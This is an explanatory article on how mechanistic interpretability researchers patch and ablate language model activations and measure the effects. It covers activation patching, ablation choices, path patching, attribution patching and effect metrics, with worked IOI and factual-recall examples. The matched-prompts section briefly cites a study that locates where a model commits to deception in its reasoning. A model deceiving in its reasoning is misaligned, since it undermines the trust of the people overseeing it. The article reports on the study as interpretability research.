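# Causal interventions on language model activations: how their effects are measured and what they show about a component's function

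## What is an intervention on an activation, and what is it meant to show?

Large language models learn their behaviour from data, so nobody writes down the steps a model goes through to answer a question. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps from the model's internal computations, and one of their standard experiments is the causal intervention on an activation. An *activation* is a vector of numbers that the model computes for a given input. A researcher changes one activation while the model runs, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and compares the output with that of an unchanged run. The part of the model whose activation the researcher changes is a *component*, which can be as large as a layer or as small as a single neuron.

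If the output changes, the component had some influence on it. Most disputes about the method are about what else a researcher can conclude.

### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token position, the *residual stream*. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each block reads the stream and adds its own output to it. If x is the stream that enters a layer, then

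x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ enters the next layer. (These formulas leave out normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors along the way.) The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vectors plus the sum of everything that earlier blocks have added. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this lets researchers split the computation into separate contributions. The contributions still depend on one another, because each block computes its output from the sum so far. Change an early one and later ones may change too.

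Attention blocks move information between positions. Each block contains several *heads* that work in parallel. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head sums the value vectors using those weights, multiplies the total by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Researchers say that a head *attends* to a token when most of the weight falls on it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a head as two units: the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices, which determine what it transmits.

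An MLP works on each position separately. It projects the position's vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and projects the result back. The entries of the larger vector are the MLP's neurons.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Many intervention studies measure the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of an incorrect alternative.

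### Why reading an activation is not enough

A simpler way to study an activation is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the activation and predicts a property of the text. The 2025 paper *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a probe that uses the first hidden layer of a translation model to predict whether the input was English or French. If the probe succeeds, the layer carries that information, but the translation model may not use it.

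*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network in which a probe can recover a value that the output doesn't depend on. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit computes i + j, another computes i + j + k, and a third copies k. The output depends only on the i + j + k unit, because the other two have output weights of zero. A probe on the i + j unit recovers that sum perfectly, but overwriting the unit with any other number would leave the output unchanged.

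They found a similar gap in a trained model, a classifier built on BERT (an early transformer) that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Probes could read the logical relation between the two sentences' object phrases at nearly every location the researchers examined. But when they swapped activations between inputs, only a few locations affected the answer in the way that relation predicts. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls it well established that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it.

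Intervening on an activation directly tests whether the model uses the information in it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that this method also has an advantage over experiments on people. A doctor who gives a patient drug A can never observe what drug B would have done to the same patient in the same circumstances. But a researcher can run a model twice on the same input, with and without the change, and keep everything else fixed.

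### The three runs of activation patching

The most common intervention is *activation patching*, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure using a pair of prompts about landmarks.

1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris", and stores the activations.
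2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and records the output. The answer should now be "Rome", and "Paris" should have a low probability.
3. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrites the activation of one component with the value stored from the clean run. All later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.

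The effect of the patch is the probability of "Paris" in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Suppose that copying the output of one MLP layer from the Eiffel Tower prompt makes the model answer "Paris" to a question about the Colosseum. Then that output must have differed between the two prompts, and the later layers must have converted that difference into a change of city. Researchers repeat the patched run for each head or layer to map the effects across the model.

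The choice of prompts determines which components such a map can show. Both prompts here are in English, name a famous building, and are followed by a place name. A component that responds only to these shared features has the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model's answer depends on it. The map therefore shows only components that respond to the difference between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum.

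Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, putting an activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. Or they can ablate the component without using a second prompt, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to an average. These methods answer somewhat different questions.

### How the method developed

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, date the first experiments of this kind to 2017 and 2018, when a few groups began forcing neurons on or off or using a probe to adjust activations. They credit Vig and colleagues with popularizing the approach in 2020.

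Vig and colleagues borrowed causal mediation analysis from medical statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its *indirect effect*, the part that comes through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate step, like the aspirin. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of about 3% to "he" and 22% to "she". Given "The man said that", it assigned about 32% to "he" and 2% to "she". The researchers then kept the prompt about the nurse and set one neuron to the value it takes for the prompt about the man. The resulting shift towards "he" was that neuron's indirect effect. In a related test on pronouns, changing the attention of only ten heads in GPT-2 small was enough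 to match the effect of changing all 144.

A year later, Geiger and colleagues used the same operation, which they called an *interchange intervention*, to test a hypothesis about an algorithm. For example, a network that adds three numbers might first add the first two and store the sum at some location. To test this, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then replace the activation at that location in the first run with the one from the second. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Any other output counts against the hypothesis, even if it differs from the original answer of 6, so this test is stricter than checking whether the output changes.

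In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their variant, *causal tracing*, adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, such as "The Space Needle", and then restores one clean activation at a time. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs had effects of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed from these results that MLP layers in the middle of the model store facts about the subject. This claim about the layers' function goes well beyond the measured effects, and they treated it as a hypothesis, which they then tested by editing the model's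 weights.

### Indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object, and the competing answer is "John", the subject. This task, called *indirect object identification* (IOI), is the example that later work has returned to most often. A short algorithm solves it: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

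GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced this performance to a proposed *circuit*, a set of connected components that does the task. The circuit contains 26 attention heads, and the table describes their main classes for the sentence above. In the notation "9.6", the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

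| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mostly to | Reported operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | "Mary" | copies the name it attends to into the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | "Mary" | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | second "John" | steers the name movers' attention away from "John" |
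| Duplicate token | two heads | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | two heads | second "John" | the word after the first "John" | sends the same signal by a different mechanism |

The circuit also includes previous token heads, which pass information to the induction heads, and backup name movers, which take over when a researcher disables the regular name movers.

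Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using *path patching*, which replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes to later components. They took the replacement values from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. When they patched the direct route from each head to the logits, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out because the logit difference fell sharply, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 because it rose. They then looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads, and from there the heads that detect the repeated name.

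Zhang and Nanda applied ordinary patching to the same model, one head at a time. Using logit difference as the measure, they identified three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the full circuit requires both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

The task remains in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and the results can be compared with an existing account of the mechanism. GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the prompts right in that study. Wang and colleagues' figure is higher, but it is based only on which of the two names scored higher, so the two results need not conflict.

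### Presence, relevance and role

The IOI heads help distinguish three claims that researchers often conflate. The first is that information is *present* in an activation, as when a probe can read the name "Mary" from it. The second is that a component is *causally relevant*, meaning that changing its activation changes the model's behaviour. The third and most demanding is that the component has a particular *causal role*, meaning that it performs a specific operation, such as copying the name it attends to.

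The unused i + j unit shows that a network can represent a value without using it. Even when a unit does affect the output, that does not establish what it computes. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that adds four numbers, 3, 4, 5 and 2. One unit computes 3 + 4 and another computes 5 + 2. Both hold the value 7 and contribute 7 to the output of 14, so a method that scores each unit by its contribution cannot distinguish them, even though they compute different sums and would hold different values on other inputs.

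The large drop in logit difference shows that the name movers are relevant, but no measurement of effect size could show that they copy names. Good evidence for copying came from separate experiments, in which Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position and computed what a name mover would write if it attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

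Wang and colleagues had less evidence about the heads that detect repetition. They checked that the duplicate token heads attend to earlier copies of a token in random sequences, but had no time to run other tests they listed, such as whether these heads copy position information. The induction heads show that a head's label can mislead readers about its role in a particular circuit. Earlier research had described them as heads that continue repeated text by raising the logit of "B" after "A B … A". In the IOI circuit, their output serves as a pointer to the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

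Recent surveys also distinguish identifying a network's components from understanding what they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats dividing the network into parts, describing a component's function and validating that description as separate steps, in that order. In the published version of their survey, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) write that identifying influential components "is not sufficient for mechanistic understanding on its own".

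## What can an activation be replaced with, and what does each replacement test?

Intervening on an activation means replacing it with another value, and the measured effect depends on that value as well as on the component. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two ways in which a replacement can damage a model's answer. The first is *deletion*, in which later layers lose the information about the input that the original activation held. The second is *spoofing*, in which the new value carries information of its own. If that value comes from a sentence about Alice, later layers may compute as though the prompt were about Alice, or they may receive a mixture of signals that never occurred in training. Researchers who ablate a component generally want to measure deletion, but the drop in performance includes both effects.

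In the table, a(x) stands for a component's activation on the input x.

| Replacement | New value | What later layers still receive from this component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | nothing |
| Mean | average of a over a set of inputs | whatever the inputs in the set have in common |
| Another input | a(x′), with x′ drawn at random | details of x′ |
| Optimal constant | the fixed value that does the least damage | nothing specific to x |
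| Noise | a(x) plus a random vector | a blurred version of the original |
| Matched prompt | a(x*), with x* a slightly altered copy of x | everything that x and x* share |

Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the new value is statistically independent of the original input. Zero, a mean, a value from a random input and a fitted constant all meet this condition. Added noise and matched prompts give *partial* ablations, which leave some information about the original input available to later layers.

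### Zero and the mean

Every head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so setting that output to zero is the same as deleting the component from the network. This removes the output's average value as well as the information it carries. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11. Only the variation around 10 conveys anything about the input, but zeroing the activation shifts it by about ten units, to a value that later layers never received in training. Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they consider the mean a slightly more principled replacement.

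Mean ablation would set this neuron to about 10. This removes the variation between inputs and keeps what is constant across them, so its effect depends on which inputs are averaged. An average over indirect object identification (IOI) sentences, unlike one over ordinary text, still reflects anything common to all IOI sentences, such as that a name comes next. Researchers can therefore choose the inputs to target a particular property. For example, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) replaced the activations of one set of neurons with their averages on text in another language, and zeroed a different set.

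In many recent models, the choice between zero and the mean makes little difference. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the top 1% of units for each of several grammatical phenomena, ablated them both ways, and correlated the accuracy losses from the two methods. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. The models with high correlations have mean activations close to zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same, while GPT-2's means often differ from zero. The choice therefore matters most for early work, much of which studied GPT-2.

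### A value from another input, and the best constant

*Resample ablation* replaces the component's activation with its activation on a randomly drawn input. The advantage is that the model really does produce this value, but the value also carries details of the other input. If a name mover's replacement output comes from a sentence whose answer is "Alice", it will raise the logit of "Alice". The measured damage then includes the effect of promoting a wrong name as well as the effect of no longer promoting the right one.

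Li and Janson's alternative is to search for the constant that does the least damage. For a model M, a set of task inputs and a loss L that compares the ablated output with the original one, the optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L(M(x; a), M(x))

where M(x; a) is the output when the component is fixed at a. They start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. No total ablation can do less damage than a*. A replacement drawn at random, independently of x, amounts to a mixture of constants, and the average loss over a mixture cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant in it. Any damage beyond that of a* must therefore come from spoofing.

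On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the damage from the optimal constant for the median head or MLP was 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 11.1% of that from zeroing. So nearly nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement. The choice of replacement also changed how the components ranked by importance. Li and Janson compared the ranking from each ablation with one from matched prompts, and the rank correlation was 0.907 for the optimal constant, about 0.83 for the mean and for resampling, and 0.590 for zero.

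*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) prunes networks by replacing units' activations with constants, and derives a formula for the best constant under a quadratic approximation of the loss. The best constant is an average of the unit's activations, with more weight on inputs where the loss curves sharply, minus a correction that depends on the gradient. It equals the ordinary mean when the curvature is the same for all inputs and the gradients sum to zero.

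Replacing an activation with an optimal constant tests how well the model could do on the task if the component gave the same output every time. The researcher fits the constant to the task, so it can encode whatever is typical of the answers. If the answer to most prompts is "Mary", the constant may favour "Mary", and the component will then look less important than it would on a balanced set of prompts.

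### Matched prompts

A matched prompt differs from the original in one chosen respect, which lets the researcher decide what information to remove. Heimersheim and Nanda give variations on "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same sentence in Italian finds where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where it represents the landmark. Patching between a prompt about the Colosseum's city and one about its country finds the parts that select which attribute to recall. The three experiments can correctly identify entirely different parts of the same model.

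Zhang and Nanda found different heads on the IOI task depending on which names they replaced. When they changed only the second "John" in "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", single-head patching missed two of the three name movers. They then kept the second "John" and replaced "Mary" and the first "John" with random names. With logit difference as the measure, patching now found all three name movers and both negative name movers, but none of the S-inhibition heads. The name movers copy the identity of a name, so they respond when the names change, while the S-inhibition heads respond to which name is repeated.

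Matched prompts also have practical limits. Patching copies vectors position by position, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens. *The Point of No Return* (2026), which looks for the sentence at which a model commits to deception in its reasoning, had to add sentences to its honest continuations until they were at least as long as the deceptive one. Li and Janson add that someone has to design the pairs by hand for each task, and that for some behaviours no suitable pair may exist. Because the altered prompt still depends on the original, the patched activation may also contain information that helps the model answer.

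### Noising and denoising

Given a clean and a corrupted prompt, researchers can patch in two directions. *Denoising* copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and checks whether the clean behaviour returns, for example by putting an Eiffel Tower activation into the run on "The Colosseum is in". *Noising* copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. Zero and mean ablation also disrupt a clean run, so they resemble noising, but they need no second prompt.

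Researchers usually read denoising as a test of *sufficiency* and noising as a test of *necessity*. A clean activation counts as sufficient if it alone restores the answer "Paris", and as necessary if replacing it alone with a corrupted one destroys that answer. Neither result implies the other, mainly because components can back each other up or depend on each other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised model, where patching one component can flip a decision even though removing any single component from the weights changes nothing.

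"Sufficient" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but the neuron's clean activation already depends on the head's output. The neuron is sufficient only in the sense that nothing else needs restoring once it has that activation.

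Noising and denoising both remain standard. The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) offers noising, denoising and zero ablation as its three patching modes. It is built for studying reward models, which score responses during training. The data for these models already come in pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, which serve as the clean and corrupted inputs.

### Added noise

Meng and colleagues' causal tracing is a form of denoising that uses random noise instead of a corrupted prompt. The researcher adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings. This method needs no matched prompt, but the original embedding remains in the sum, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that at a slightly lower noise level the model can still recover the right answer.

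In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise in this procedure with swapping the key tokens for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they built 145 pairs of prompts with equal token counts and restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token, several adjacent layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring these outputs had a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped tokens, the peak barely stood out. It was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together. Restoring several layers at once also raised the peak, typically to at least 20% above the sum of the single-layer effects. The evidence that factual recall is concentrated in the middle MLP layers was therefore partly a product of the method.

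In tests on indirect object identification (IOI), the second "John" was either corrupted with noise or replaced with "Mary", and a head counted as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the measure, swapping the name detected one name mover, no duplicate token heads and three S-inhibition heads, while adding noise detected no name movers, one duplicate token head and two S-inhibition heads. With logit difference as the measure, the two methods disagreed only about the duplicate token head. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did addition and subtraction, swapping numbers gave a sharper peak than adding noise, by up to a factor of four, so noise doesn't always exaggerate effects.

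Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disturbs the model's normal operation in addition to hiding information, and they offered evidence from individual heads.

- **Head 0.10.** On clean prompts this head attends from the second "John" to the first and helps the model to notice the repetition. Under noise, patching gave it a negative effect, as if it harmed performance, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly.
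- **Name movers.** On clean prompts these heads put an average attention weight of 0.58 on "Mary". Swapping tokens preserved the pattern, with the roles of the two names exchanged. Under noise the weights were 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".
- **Restoring their input.** The S-inhibition heads largely determine where the name movers attend. On a scale where 1 is the clean logit difference, restoring the S-inhibition heads' values brought the swapped run to 1.04 but the noisy run only to 0.49.

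Once noise has hidden the second "John", the prompt no longer shows which name is repeated, so a model working normally might also divide its attention. The divided attention alone is therefore not strong evidence of a malfunction. The failed restoration is harder to explain this way, because the restored values contain exactly the missing information. Zhang and Nanda called their evidence tentative and recommended swapping tokens wherever a suitable pair exists.

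A year later, Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant in place of the noisy subject. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant, so noise had left more of the subject's information intact. The constant also gave a sharper map. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, whereas no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. In Zhang and Nanda's comparison, noise had instead sharpened the map, so its bias is difficult to predict or correct.

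Heimersheim and Nanda reported in 2024 that researchers had mostly stopped using Gaussian noise. Matched inputs have since become the norm. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which pairs every prompt with a counterfactual prompt that has its own answer. Recent studies also add controls. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studied models that process speech and patched hidden states at the answer position in a late layer. Patching in the two directions shifted the output in opposite ways. The same patch in an early layer had almost no effect, so swapping hidden states was not enough by itself to produce the result. Patching all positions at once changed the output, but the shifts were not consistently opposite.

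### Patching one connection

Patching a component changes what every later component receives from it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that this cannot tell apart. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and strengthens or weakens its signal. *Path patching* separates them by changing what a single later component receives. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the procedure in terms of a sender, a receiver and a set of frozen components:

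1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Run it on the first prompt with the sender set to its value from the second. Hold the frozen components at their values for the first prompt, and record what the receiver computes.
3. Run it on the first prompt once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value. Everything after the receiver computes as usual.

The frozen components block the indirect routes from sender to receiver. Simpler versions freeze nothing, and the effect then includes those routes.

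*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) applied the technique to sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 45. MLP 10 adds its output to the residual stream, which layer 11 reads and the final matrix then converts to logits. The researchers changed only MLP 10's direct contribution to the logits and kept the input to layer 11 the same, so any change in the answer had to come from that direct contribution. They took the replacement values from prompts in which the first year ends in 01. A component that normally promotes years after 45 then promotes years after 01, so its contribution is easy to see in the model's errors.

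*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extended the method from single connections to any set of paths through the network, so that researchers can test a claim about a whole circuit. *APP* (2025) lists path patching among the most common techniques for finding circuits. The drawback is that testing each connection separately takes many runs. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads but 9,504 pairs of a head and another head in a later layer, before counting the MLPs or the separate queries, keys and values.

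### Estimating many effects from gradients

*Attribution patching* reduces this cost by estimating the effects instead of measuring them. Let M(a) be the output measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the change that the patch would make. The exact effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

and attribution patching estimates it as

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

where ∇M(a) is the gradient, which gives the rate at which M changes as each entry of a changes. One backward pass computes the gradients for all components together, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of components.

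The estimate assumes that M keeps changing at its initial rate all the way along δ. For example, if the activation is a single number a and M(a) = a², a patch that moves a from 1 to 3 has a true effect of 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is only 2 × 2 = 4. If the patch moved a from 0 to 2, the gradient at 0 would be zero and so would the estimate, although the true effect is 4. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this second failure and its usual remedy, *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. For the patch from 1 to 3, the average gradient is 4, so the estimate becomes 4 × 2 = 8, which is correct.

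In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced the error in real models mainly to the second-order term that the formula omits, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. H captures the curvature from everything between the component and the output. This curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the component's own nonlinearity and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based on the component alone made the estimates far worse. Their method computes the full term with one extra backward pass. Where δ is large, they split the patch into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

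| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Errors of this size can change which heads a researcher includes in a circuit. On the IOI task, head 4.11 of GPT-2 had the seventh-largest effect under exact patching, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved the head up to 12th. For factual recall, the correction barely improved the estimates, which remain poor.

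Other refinements change how gradients pass through particular operations. GIM, for example, adjusts the gradient through the softmax function. Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of single heads on 12 of 13 tasks, though its developers designed it to find connections in circuits.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses measured errors to correct the estimates. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's error was similar from prompt to prompt. Many of the errors on a single prompt also had the same sign, so the method patches a small sample of components exactly and shifts the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time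 to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. For average effects over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error by 75% to 79%. These last results are for attention heads in two Qwen models, so they aren't directly comparable with the table, but they suggest that exact measurements can help on a task where second-order correction does not.

The plain estimate is more accurate in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation was 0.946. In π0.5, exact patching showed that changing direction words had a negative effect, but attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change tested. Accuracy also depends on the type of component. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker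 gradient methods ranked attention heads much as the best methods did, but ranked MLP blocks differently.

*Direct attribution* takes less compute than attribution patching. It measures how far a component's output points in the direction that raises the final score, and ignores what later layers do with that output. Nadaf compared it with exact patching in two reward models and found rank correlations of −0.256 and −0.027, so it did not reliably indicate which components mattered. Attribution patching accounts for later layers, but only to first order, so researchers use it mainly to choose which components to patch exactly.

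## How should the size of an effect be measured?

A patch can change the logit of every token in the vocabulary. To compare components, researchers have to reduce these changes to a single number, and they can do so in many ways. In the example below, the same patch recovers from 0% to 48% of the clean behaviour, depending on the measure.

Most measures fit the same template. Let m be a quantity that depends on the output, such as the probability of "Paris". The raw effect of a denoising patch is m_patched − m_corrupted. Dividing it by the whole gap between the two original runs gives the *recovery*:

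R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

R is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean value. It is negative when a patch makes the answer worse, and it can exceed 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a circuit can recover more than the full model's logit difference. If m is a distance from the clean run, m_clean is zero and the formula simplifies to R = 1 − m_patched / m_corrupted.

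Zhang and Nanda define the effect on logit difference as a recovery, but define the effects on probability and KL divergence as raw differences. An effect of 0.1 may therefore mean a tenth of the gap or a change of ten percentage points in probability.

### What each measure leaves out

In the table, r is the clean answer ("Paris") and r′ is the corrupted one ("Rome"). The logit of token t is ℓ(t), and its probability is P(t). The hidden state h is the residual stream vector at some later layer. P and h without a subscript are from the run that the researcher compares with the clean run.

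| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | P(r) | how the other tokens share the remaining probability |
| Logit difference | ℓ(r) − ℓ(r′) | every token except r and r′ |
| KL divergence from the clean run | KL(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ P_clean(t) ln[P_clean(t) / P(t)] | mostly, which of the wrong tokens gain |
| Reverse KL divergence | KL(P ‖ P_clean) = Σ P(t) ln[P(t) / P_clean(t)] | mostly, tokens that have become improbable |
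| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ KL(P_clean ‖ M) + ½ KL(P ‖ M), with M = ½(P_clean + P) | most differences between predictions that are already far from the clean one |
| Flip rate | share of prompts on which the top token changes | any change that leaves the top token in place |
| Euclidean distance | ‖h_clean − h‖ | whether later layers use the direction of the change |
| Cosine distance | 1 − (h_clean · h) / (‖h_clean‖ ‖h‖) | the same, and the lengths of the vectors |

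Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits are meaningful. The difference between the logits of two answers, r and r′, equals ln[P(r) / P(r′)], the log of the odds between them.

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. KL(P_clean ‖ P) weights each token by its clean probability, so it is large when the patched model gives little probability to the clean model's answer. The reverse form, KL(P ‖ P_clean), weights each token by its patched probability, so it is large when the patched model gives high probability to a token that was improbable in the clean run. KL divergence can also measure effects beyond a single answer, such as how one step of written reasoning affects later steps. Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and at most ln 2 (about 0.693), which stops a few extreme prompts from dominating an average.

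The flip rate is easy to interpret but coarse. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses questions with four options and checks whether a patch gives the correct one the highest logit. It also uses a finer measure, the change in the correct option's logit relative to the change in the average logit of all four. Some components support the correct answer by lowering the other options' logits, and measuring only the correct option's logit would miss them. Interchange intervention accuracy is similar to the flip rate, but a hypothesised algorithm determines what the new answer should be.

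The distance between hidden states can be measured without an answer token, so it suits behaviours that develop over a long text. But it weights all directions equally, while later layers may amplify some directions and hardly respond to others. It also doesn't show which answer the change favours.

### One patch, eight measurements

In a simplified example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The softmax function computes the probability of a token t with logit ℓ(t) by dividing e^ℓ(t) by the sum of the exponentials of all three logits. In the patched run, the logit is 2 for Paris and 4 and 0 for the other two tokens, so P(Paris) = e² / (e² + e⁴ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 62.99 = 0.1173.

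| Run | Logits (Paris, Rome, other) | P(Paris) | P(Rome) | P(other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (4, 0, 0) | 0.9647 | 0.0177 | 0.0177 |
| Corrupted | (0, 4, 0) | 0.0177 | 0.9647 | 0.0177 |
| Patched | (2, 4, 0) | 0.1173 | 0.8668 | 0.0159 |

**Logit difference.** The values are 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run.

R = (−2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 2/8 = 25%

**Probability.** The patch raises P(Paris) by about ten percentage points.

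R = (0.1173 − 0.0177) / (0.9647 − 0.0177) = 0.0996 / 0.9470 = 10.5%

**KL divergence from the clean run.** The corrupted and patched runs lie at these distances:

KL(P_clean ‖ P_corrupted) = 0.9647 × 4 − 0.0177 × 4 + 0 = 3.788

KL(P_clean ‖ P_patched) = 0.9647 × ln(0.9647/0.1173) + 0.0177 × ln(0.0177/0.8668) + 0.0177 × ln(0.0177/0.0159) = 2.033 − 0.069 + 0.002 = 1.966

R = 1 − 1.966 / 3.788 = 48%

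The patch adds 2 to the logit of "Paris", which raises the logit difference by 2 out of a gap of 8. The probability of "Paris" rises only from 1.8% to 11.7%, because "Rome" is still two logits ahead and takes most of the total. KL divergence from the clean run puts 96% of its weight on "Paris", so it nearly equals the change in that token's log probability. On a log scale the rise is large, because ln P(Paris) goes from −4.04 to −2.14, almost halfway to the clean value of −0.04.

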